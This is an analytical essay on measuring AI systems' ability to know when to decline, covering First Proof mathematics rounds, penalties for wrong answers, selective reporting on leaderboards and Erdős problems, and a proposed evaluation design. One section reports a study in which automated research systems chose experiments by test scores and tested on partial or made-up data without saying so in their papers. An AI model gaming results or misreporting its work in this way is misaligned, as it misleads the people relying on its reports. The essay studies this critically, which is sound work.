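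ProofCouncil relied mainly on the same model as ChatGPT, so the underlying model is unlikely to explain the contrast, but the instructions may. OpenAI had supplied a prompt that told ChatGPT to work very hard and not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". A model cannot report failure without disobeying this instruction, so ChatGPT's five failed proofs are poor evidence about whether it could have recognised them as failures.

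Momus's three admissions are also hard to interpret. Its developers reported that timeouts or similar faults corrupted at least four calls to the model. One sign of these faults was a disclaimer the harness inserted into the output, which a reader could mistake for the model's own doubt.

### The problem that ProofCouncil missed

ProofCouncil's blank in June was problem 6. Timeouts at OpenAI's servers caused it, so it is no evidence of either good or bad monitoring.

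Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have earned a flawless verdict on problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other one. However, ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 came from a separate retry, according to a footnote on running times. ProofCouncil's blank remained in the results. Two systems with the same main model can thus end up with a pass and a blank partly because one of them got another try.

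Later accounts of the result vary. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system solved "six or seven" of the ten problems. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round. That implies a score of seven in June, one more than the referees passed. The announcement does not explain the difference, but counting the missing problem as solved would account for it.

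### Who catches the errors

A later experiment on the June problems suggests how much a separate check can add to a model's own judgement. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes Ansatz, a harness from UCLA in which several AI workers submit intermediate results and a separate verifier decides which to accept. In one variation, the researchers removed the verifier and had the workers judge their own submissions using the same instructions.

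The workers rejected only three of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the results they had accepted and rejected 20. The researchers deliberately included the most important results in that sample, so the 10% rejection rate may not hold for the rest, and no person checked whether the verifier was right. Still, both roles used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of the difference probably came from having a fresh session review the work.

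### October 2026: a penalty for wrong answers

The third round kept the 24-hour limit and the blind referees, and its problems had proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees scored the correctness of each proof from −1 to 1, and a problem with no submission scored zero. An average score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

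Five systems took part:

- ProofCouncil now used GPT-6 Astra and several other models.
- GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, ran without a harness.
- MerLean, a harness from another outside team, also used OpenAI models.
- Siege was a workflow that Anthropic supplied for its model Claude Opus 5.5.
- Humanize used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download.

First Proof reports nine correct solutions for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra and none for Humanize. *Continual Graph Memory*, which reproduces the organisers' scores, gives the same figures and also lists four for MerLean and three for Siege. Siege declined to submit solutions to problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks unsubmitted problems only for Siege, so the other four systems attempted every problem.

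Siege was right on three of the five problems it answered, or 60%. GPT-6 Astra answered every problem and was right on 70%. A random half of Astra's answers would contain 3.5 right and 1.5 wrong on average, slightly better than Siege's three and two. Siege may still have chosen well which problems to decline, because its underlying model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have solved fewer problems than Astra. First Proof did not test Claude Opus 5.5 without Siege.

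Despite the penalty, the weakest system, Humanize, submitted ten proofs instead of declining. All ten had major errors, and it would have scored higher by submitting nothing. A penalty can change a system's behaviour only if the developers account for it or the prompt includes it. Declining also brought little public reward, because the headline of First Proof's announcement gives the number of problems solved, which treats Siege's five blanks the same as five wrong proofs.

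### How the ranking depends on the penalty

The next table shows how the five systems would rank under different penalties. It gives one point for each correct solution and treats every submission below 0.5 as wrong. (First Proof's own totals would differ, because an imperfect proof can score anywhere between −1 and 0.5.)

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty | 9-point penalty |
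|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −14 | −50 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −3 | −15 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −90 |
| An empty sheet | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Siege produced three correct proofs and two wrong ones, while MerLean produced four correct and six wrong. MerLean ranks higher if there is no penalty for errors, but Siege ranks higher if each error loses more than a quarter of a point. Siege is probably the better of the two for a mathematician who has to read every proof.

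Siege overtakes GPT-6 Astra only when the penalty for an error exceeds four points. At penalties that high, both systems have negative scores, so a user who dislikes errors that much would do better to use neither. No penalty puts Siege ahead of ProofCouncil, which had more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, or about $926 extra for each additional problem it solved. It also failed on a problem about geodesic boundaries that only Astra solved, with a score of 0.67. Someone who picked the better of the two submissions for each problem after grading could report ten out of ten, just as picking the better of Aletheia's two versions gave six out of six.

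### What Siege would have answered

If Siege would have failed on all five problems it declined, it could solve three of the ten, and its choices of which to answer had an AUROC of 0.86. If it would have solved three of the five, it could solve six of the ten, and the AUROC drops to 0.50. If it would have solved all five, it could solve eight of the ten, and its choices were much worse than random, with an AUROC of 0.19.

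The other systems' results do little to narrow this range. ProofCouncil solved four of the five problems that Siege declined, and GPT-6 Astra solved the other, so AI systems could solve all five. But ProofCouncil and Astra used different models from Siege's, and Siege may still have been right to give up on problems that they could solve.

Two of the problems Siege declined, 4 and 9, seem to have been unusually hard. When the UCLA team ran Ansatz on the October problems, it failed to solve either of them within its time cap. That is weak evidence of good judgement by Siege, since a system that declined five problems at random would decline both 22% of the time.

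What Ansatz did next shows why a timeout is different from declining. The researchers lifted the cap and let it continue from its saved work. It then produced a proof for problem 4 that its own verifier accepted, after a consultation with another copy of the model corrected its approach. Problem 9 remained unsolved. At the time cap, the two blanks would have looked identical. (No expert has graded Ansatz's proofs, so even its success on problem 4 is provisional.)

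It is also unclear whether Claude Opus 5.5 itself declined or a checking step in Siege rejected its proofs. First Proof published the logs and source code, so outsiders can investigate this, which they could not do for OpenAI's olympiad model. But a harness can record a server error as a rejection, as happened in *Viva La Vida*, so the logs need careful reading.

### Ten problems are too few

Even a complete set of forced answers from a single round would not settle whether a system can tell which problems it can solve. Suppose Siege could not solve any of the five problems it declined. A system that could solve the same three problems but declined five at random would still have a one in twelve chance of declining only problems it could not solve. For Aletheia A, the equivalent chance is one in fourteen.

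The gap between Siege and GPT-6 Astra is even less certain. If each of Siege's submissions had a 70% chance of being right, the same as Astra's, Siege would still have a 47% chance of getting three or fewer of its five right. Combining the rounds would not help much, because the problems, models and rules all changed between them. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro was prompted not to give up, while in October its successor faced a penalty for errors.

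Collecting forced answers would at least be simple, because a harness can record its best attempt and its verdict separately. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems that does this. In each round of its single-model tests, the model makes 128 attempts at a proof and then checks each distinct proof 64 times. The harness accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks produce a usable score and every usable score is full marks. If no proof passes after eight rounds, the harness submits the highest-ranked one anyway.

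An independent jury then grades every submitted proof, including those the harness had not accepted. The results therefore show which problems the harness would have left blank under a stricter rule, and whether it would have been right. If Siege had saved its best attempt at each of the five problems it declined, First Proof's referees could have graded those attempts too, without counting them towards its score.

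## Audits of what gets reported

In First Proof's June round, the organisers ran every system themselves, so no developer could enter repeatedly and keep only the best result. Few published results have this safeguard. Several groups have tried to measure how much selective reporting happens elsewhere and how much it changes the reported scores.

### The best of ten equal runs

Suppose a company tests a model with a true accuracy of 50% on 100 questions. Chance gives the score a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100). If the company runs ten such tests and publishes only the highest score, the published score will average about 57.7%, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

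| Runs | Expected best score, 100 questions | Expected best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 27 | 60.0% | 53.2% |

These figures assume that chance affects every question, as it does when each run uses a new set. Chance has less effect when the runs repeat the same questions. Suppose the model always gets 40 of the 100 right, always gets another 40 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the last 20. The standard deviation is then only 2.2 points, and the best of ten runs scores, on average, 3.4 points above the model's mean.

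The same is true of rates of declining and error. A model might average 45 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 35 declined questions per 100. If its developer runs it on ten fresh sets of 100 questions and publishes the run with the fewest errors, that run would be expected to show about 48 right, 14 wrong and 38 declined. Accuracy when answering rises from 69% to more than 77%, and the model declines more often. A reader would probably attribute this to better monitoring, although every run used the same model with the same threshold. Another test on fresh questions would show that the result was luck, since the errors would return to about 20.

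### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the leaderboard using records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

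They found that the operators let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of their preferred version. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

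To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who kept the highest-scoring of several versions whose true ratings averaged 1,200. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, which conflicts with the gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in their fuller description. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 50-point lead about 57%.

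Their experiments on the real leaderboard help show which figure is more plausible. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those are 95% margins, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 could easily arise by chance. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points above the average, and the best of 27 about 22 points above it.

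The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. If private versions typically vary as much as this pair, choosing the best of ten would raise the score by about 50 points. This suggests that the 100-point figure is high, although one pair is weak evidence.

Part of such a gain can be real. If the versions differ in quality, the highest scorer is more likely to be one that voters prefer, and users benefit if the developer releases it. Suppose the versions' true ratings and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 11 points. The best of ten would then score about 24 points above average, with half of that gain due to luck. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify hiding the other scores, and it doesn't help a developer who enters only once.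 In another of the simulations, a family of models with a lower average rating overtook a better one because its developer could pick from several versions.

Private testing also had a benefit that didn't depend on luck. Developers whose models appear more often collect more of the visitors' prompts, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

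The operators can also leave models out of contests. Their records listed 47 models as retired, but the audit found 205 that had almost stopped appearing without an announcement.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. They raised this with the operators in November 2024. A month later, the operators published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, and the researchers think their questions partly prompted it. They report that models continued to appear at different rates afterwards.

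The audit shows that large developers have tested many versions on Chatbot Arena and published one score. A company could do the same with an error rate, but the audit is no evidence about how often developers choose versions for how well they decline to answer, because Chatbot Arena does not count refusals.

### Do models score higher on the benchmarks that developers publish?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for a broader effect and found no clear sign of it. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. The expected score is

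score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year.

To test for gaming, the team compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result with ten on which none had. If developers tuned their models to the first group, or reported results on it selectively, models should look more capable there. They did, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier.

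The team then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. Gaps as large as the real one were common. Depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, the p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant.

This finding is compatible with the one about Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is not among the 38 benchmarks, and the data cannot include private versions that a developer never released. Ho and colleagues also labelled benchmarks rather than individual results. Many of the scores came from Epoch AI's own tests of released models, and a retest removes the luck that selection adds. If a developer picks the luckiest of ten versions on one benchmark, its score should fall when Epoch AI tests it again.

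The comparison is also too small to rule much out. With 19 benchmarks, an advantage of 0.12 units could be due to chance or a real effect of about that size. The label is coarse, since a benchmark counts as a developers' benchmark if one company has reported one result on it. The researchers also selected results themselves, keeping the highest score when a model had several under different test settings. They did this for both groups, so it should not bias the comparison much, but it may have raised scores in general.

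The two studies therefore suggest that selection can raise a particular published number well above what a retest would show, without making models look much better across many benchmarks. The first finding is more relevant to a claim about declining, which usually rests on one or two benchmarks.

### Settings that nobody recorded

Even a single, honestly reported run can mislead readers who don't know how the tester set it up. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked which details accompanied them.

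For most results, the audit looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also needed details such as the harness. At least one required item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The output limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

The output limit matters when counting refusals because a model that reaches it leaves a blank without having declined, as with a timeout. Changing the limit between an old model and a new one could therefore change the number of blanks. The experiments with GPT-4o and Gemma showed that the wording of the prompt matters at least as much, but the minimal set of details doesn't include it, so a result could pass this check without any indication of whether the prompt invited the model to decline.

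Developers' own results had larger gaps. In the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside group had reported a score, the outside groups' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Some of these gaps may come from how Reuel and colleagues assembled the collection, which drew on leaderboards, testing software and community contributions. It could easily lack a setting that a company published only in a long report.

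Independent checks are rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Differences in setup could explain much of this, and so could chance, because the 5% threshold isn't adjusted for the number of questions in a benchmark.

The audit covers information missing from published results. It cannot count unpublished results, which are the ones the best-of-ten arithmetic is about. One of its fields is for a link to a plan registered before the test, and no benchmark in the collection had one.

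### Counting the problems that failed

Research mathematics offers some unusually clear examples of selective reporting, because a developer can give a model hundreds of open problems and announce only those it solves. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed many conjectures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of Erdős's problems, each marked roughly as open or solved.

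Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, the system it also entered in First Proof, on 700 problems that the list marked as open. An AI system screened the answers, and human experts judged those that remained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the outcome.

| Result | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked open and tried | 700 | 100% |
| Resolved | 13 | 1.9% |
| Of these, already solved in published work | 8 | 1.1% |
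| Of these, apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

A press release could truthfully announce answers to 13 problems that had been marked open. The full count shows that Aletheia found something apparently new on fewer than one in a hundred. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the number of problems Aletheia solved by itself at four rather than five.)

*From Solvers to Research* cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and existing proofs that the team found, and the 700 problems were labelled open without anyone separately confirming that they were unsolved. Still, the team had little room to choose easy targets, because the list had 685 open problems at the end of October 2025, so 700 must be close to all of them.

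Aletheia also did not necessarily recognise its failures on the other 687 problems. The screening and the experts both removed answers, so the 687 could include problems for which it presented a false proof as correct.

A claim about GPT-5 in October 2025 went wrong for a different reason. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by the model. Kevin Weil, a former OpenAI vice-president, had posted that GPT-5 found solutions to Erdős problems, but those solutions already existed, and he later deleted the post. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe how the model searched the published literature and found solutions to ten problems marked as open and partial progress on ten more.

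Finding those papers was useful, since "open" on Bloom's list means roughly, according to Sawhney and Sellke, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. But finding an existing solution is different from proving the result. If Google DeepMind had described its results in the same way, it would have claimed 13 solutions instead of five. Publishing the number of attempts would not have prevented this mistake, because the problem was what counted as a success.

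### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's later announcements varied in how much they revealed about failures. When an internal model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, the company said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". The statement eWeek quotes does not include the number of problems in the collection.

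On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released results that a version of its Astra model had produced on ten problems, each with a proof that a computer could check. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who read this as the cost of each problem, noted that the figure came with no information about how many problems had cost as much without being solved.

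A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems to get its ten proofs. That would be a success rate of about 2%. If failures cost as much as successes, the cost per proof, counting failures, would be about 50 times the published price. The failure rate doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but someone planning to use the model on their own problem needs to know how often it fails.

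The October release was more open. OpenAI promised statistics on the number of problems attempted in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the company's figure as about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days after it appeared, in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

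| Result | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Full or partial results released | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full, according to OpenAI | About 234 | 6% |
| Released with a complete computer-checkable proof | About 156 | 4% |

The success rate is 9%, 6% or 4%, depending on what counts as success. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive" but point out that 9% is well below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The choice of problems can easily produce a gap like that, because a company can raise its success rate by trying easier ones. Even a complete count of attempts therefore means little without a list of the problems.

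One of the most important results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. It should perhaps not be counted in the same success rate as the rest, because OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing.

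The total of 4,000 also doesn't show how the model's attempts ended on the roughly 3,600 problems without a released result. As with Aletheia, those attempts could include false proofs that a checker or a person removed.

The errors that got through are easier to see, but only in results that someone has checked. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, too few to show how the model usually behaves when it fails, even if all ten were typical successes.

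### When the research system chooses the results

AI research systems can now propose an idea, run experiments and write a paper about them, deciding for themselves which experiments to report rather than leaving that to a person. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for selective reporting and three related faults.

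They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. As usual in machine learning, the task had separate questions for training the program, comparing versions of it (validation) and a final test. Researchers are supposed to use the test questions only once, at the end, because choosing among versions by their test scores brings back the best-of-ten problem.

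The check for selective reporting had three steps:

1. The researchers let each system carry out a project and took five of its experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike.
2. They made a second set in which they reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. The experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score.
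3. They gave both sets to the part of the system that decides which experiment deserves to go in the paper.

A system that chose properly would pick the same experiment from both sets. Instead, both systems systematically favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the training and validation scores were poor. Nobody had told them to report only good results, but their designers had given the selection step access to the test scores, and it used those scores to choose.

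This inflates results more when the test is small. Picking the best of five equally good methods with about 50% accuracy would add only about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 test questions, as in this experiment, but nearly six with 100. An automated system can also easily try far more than five methods.

The other checks gave mixed results. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked whichever measure of success made them look best. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, which is careless but not self-serving. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not. Both systems sometimes tested their methods on only part of the data, or on data they had made up, without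 saying so in the papers they wrote. In at least one such case, the recorded reason was to save time.

These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But the fault lies in the design rather than in any one model, so a more capable model in the same harness could repeat it. A system like this might recognise that nine experiments had failed, abandon them, and report only the tenth.

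Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four faults. It classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the finished paper, about as well as guessing, and 74% when also given the system's logs and code.

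## A test that would separate the explanations

Forced answers can show whether a model solves more problems, confidence ratings whether it monitors itself better, and logs who withheld each answer. Researchers have usually collected only one or two of these at a time. A test that collected all of them, for an old model and a new one, would have eight steps:

1. An independent tester publishes the plan and the analysis before running anything. This stops anyone from choosing the measure of success after seeing the results.
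2. The tester, not the developer, runs fixed versions of both models and logs every attempt. Nobody can then pick the best of several runs.
3. The questions are new and evenly spread in difficulty. This rules out memorised answers, and monitoring scores that look good only because the test mixed trivial questions with impossible ones.
4. Both models answer every question in forced-answer sessions and rate their confidence. This separates better solving from better monitoring.
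5. In separate sessions, both models may decline, under at least three stated penalties for errors. This isolates caution.
6. The tester records the cause of every missing answer, so that a filter or a timeout can't pass for self-knowledge.
7. Graders mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This removes differences that come from the grading.
8. The tester publishes every run, whatever the result.

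*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) seems to be the closest evaluation so far. Moon gave 1,000 factual questions to four small open models, each saved at three stages of training. The models answered with and without the option to decline, under five stated thresholds, and Moon recorded their confidence. Moon also fixed the main hypotheses before grading and checked the graders blind. But Moon ran each prompt only once, used no harness and did not try to work out how much of the change between stages came from capability, monitoring and caution.

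### Custody and registration

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts long-standing rules for trials in medicine and psychology to experiments that give some people AI help and withhold it from others. The guidance excludes tests of models alone, but most of its safeguards apply to them too. Under the guidance, researchers should register their plan publicly before collecting data, name one primary outcome, explain every departure from the plan and require a p-value below 0.005 for a new causal claim. For this test, the plan would also fix the model versions, prompts, time limits and number of attempts.

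The guidance describes four levels of openness. At the first, researchers disclose what they did, and at the second, they share their data and code. At the third, an independent party confirms that the materials are complete and that the registration came before the data. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the experiment. According to the guidance, registration gives weak protection if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. A company could register ten tests and publish only one. Numbering every run in a log that the tester holds would show which runs weren't published.

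Moon's study shows how hard the third level is for a researcher working alone. Moon stored a digital fingerprint of the plan so that any later change could be detected, but describes the record as self-attested. The only outside timestamp is for the version from just before grading, when some of the models' outputs already existed.

The tester also has to be independent. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy their services. They cite minimum conditions proposed by third-party evaluators, covering access to models, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

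Both models should run during the same few days because the old one may become unavailable. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, had this problem when a provider delisted a model. If the models run on the developer's servers, the developer can see the questions, so a second test would need new ones.

### New questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful pattern for the questions. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related versions. The researchers wrote new questions to start each family and published only about a fifth of the exam. They tested models without tools or harnesses so that the results would reflect the model alone.

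They also asked each question more than once. The five best of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and at least once in every family, but they were right every time in only 86% of families, on average. Across all 18 models, the share of families with at least one right answer was 8 to 80 percentage points higher than the share with only right answers.

A model that gets a question right 70% of the time has a 99% chance of answering correctly at least once in four tries, but only a 24% chance of getting all four right. Forcing a single answer to a question the model declined can therefore make a correct refusal look like a mistake. Suppose the forced answer happens to be right, but over many tries the model is right only a quarter of the time. With a one-point penalty for errors, it should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, so it was correct to decline.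 Four tries are too few to judge a single question, because two right out of four fits any true rate from about 7% to 93%, but the tester can pool the tries across all the declined questions.

Asking related versions of a question can also help show why a model declined. If it declines one wording and correctly answers another, it probably reacted to the wording rather than to a lack of knowledge.

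This test should not reuse the exam's method of selecting questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Choosing questions that the old model fails would favour the new one, even if the two were equally good overall but had different weak spots. The difficulty ratings should therefore come from people, or from models outside the comparison. The tester can then sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty, with the same number in each, and calculate the Type-2 AUROC within each band.

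Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't guarantee that it measures what users need. In a simulation of AI companies and their customers, Dave and colleagues found that secrecy brought most scores closer to customer satisfaction but moved a few further away. They present this as a hypothesis to test, not as evidence about real companies.

### Forced and free sessions

Each session starts without any context from earlier ones. In the forced sessions, the model must answer and then rate its confidence. The prompt states that wrong answers lose no points, so guessing can only help its score. In the free sessions, the model gets the same question but can decline, and an error loses one, three or nine points. These penalties set the confidence thresholds for answering at 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively.

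The test should ask for a confidence rating only in the forced sessions, because asking for it could change the model's decision to decline. For a similar reason, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes a condition that offers the option to decline without asking for a rating. It compares this condition with a forced one and with others that first ask the model to rate its confidence, effort or ability.

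The penalties have to differ enough to affect whether the model answers. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions without their correct option, offers four points for a right answer and deducts half a point, one point or two points for a wrong one. The confidence thresholds for answering are therefore only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that is usually at least a third sure of its answer would have no reason to change its behaviour.

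Using three penalties also shows whether the instruction affects caution at all, which Moon's results make doubtful for small models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models decline 5.5 percentage points less often. A tester who used a single threshold and gave only the new model the added line could therefore report a large rise in declining that was caused by the prompt. Both models need identical prompts, and the tester should repeat the comparison with a second wording.

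Frontier models respond somewhat better. Moon notes that in Kalai and colleagues' own trial, four of them declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than if they had declined every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering almost every question even when the penalty was high enough that they should have declined most.

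How the prompt expresses the incentive matters too. In *I-CALM* (2026), raising the penalty for an error from one point to 100 barely changed the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. Either change should have made the model decline nearly everything.

If prompting doesn't change how cautious a model is, the tester can set the level of caution by withholding every forced answer below a chosen confidence threshold. When Moon did this, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. This method requires converting each model's confidence into a probability, using questions with known answers. Those questions should come from the same pool as the test. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another,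 the result at the 75% threshold was worse than declining every question.

A model may also give different answers in the forced and free sessions. Moon found that when the models chose which questions to decline, they lost about 7 more right answers per 100 declined questions than if they had withheld the same number of their least confident answers. Adjusting for answers that changed between sessions moved that figure to 1 with one method and 15 with another.

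*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* avoids the problem by having the model answer and then choose, in the same session, whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Its main measure is the rate of withdrawing wrong answers minus the rate of withdrawing right ones. This equals H − F, the difference between the two rates of answering, so the AUROC formula still applies. Withdrawing an answer is not quite the same as declining to give one, but a third set of sessions in this format would show how much of any result comes from changed answers.

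### Accounting for every blank

The tester codes each missing answer as declined by the model, removed by the harness, lost when the run timed out or broke down, or withheld by a person. To separate the first two, the tester runs each model inside its harness and alone. Swapping harnesses between models, where the software allows it, shows whether a rise in missing answers comes from the model or the harness.

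Researchers treat breakdowns in different ways. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, marks a reply as wrong if the length limit cuts it off before a readable answer, but acknowledges that the harness causes some of these failures. *CogArena* excludes failures caused by incompatibility between a model and its software. Zhang and colleagues compare methods only on questions where all of them produced a usable reply, so that their own method doesn't benefit from other methods' formatting errors.

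Each choice is defensible, but they give different results. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong, and the length limit cuts off its other ten replies. Its forced accuracy is 60% if the ten count as wrong and 67% if they are left out. The plan should name one rule, and the tester should also report the result under the others.

The test must define what counts as a refusal, because the measured rate can depend on the scoring method. Moon compared a grader that judged the content of each reply with a rule that checked the first sentence for an abstention phrase. For one reasoning model, the grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule classified 1%.

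### Checking the graders

Human graders alone are not a safe standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a computing study in which 28 graders showed almost no agreement despite sharing a marking scheme. AI graders can be consistent without being accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that most of the AI judges it audited gave essays stable scores, but on three of four essay sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than trained human raters were from each other.

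Blind grading therefore needs a check for bias toward either model's writing style. The 2026 guidance on trials recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and measuring how well graders agree. The tester can also include answers already known to be right or wrong, written in both the old model's style and the new one's. If graders mark down correct answers more often in one style, the tester can estimate the bias and correct for it.

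Moon's audit shows that the choice of grader can change the results. On a random sample of 240 replies, an AI grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97% of the time, and a simple matching rule 84% of the time. Most of Moon's main findings held under both graders, but two of the three that compared the models' decisions with their confidence did not.

### Reading the results

The next table compares the new model with the old one in the outside tester's runs. The confidence column describes how well a model's confidence in its forced answers separates right answers from wrong ones among questions in the same difficulty band.

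| Forced answers right | Confidence | Blanks in the free sessions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | More informative | More, by the model | Better monitoring |
| More | No change | Any number, by the model | Better solving |
| No change | No change | More, on the least confident answers | More caution |
| No change | No change | Same number, but now on the least confident answers | Better use of existing confidence |
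| No change | No change | More, on questions that sound hard, including ones it can solve | Avoidance of hard-looking questions |
| No change | No change | More, by the harness | A stricter or better filter |
| No change | No change | More, from timeouts | Tighter limits or a slower system |
| No change | No change | No more than before | Selective reporting, luck or different settings in the published result |

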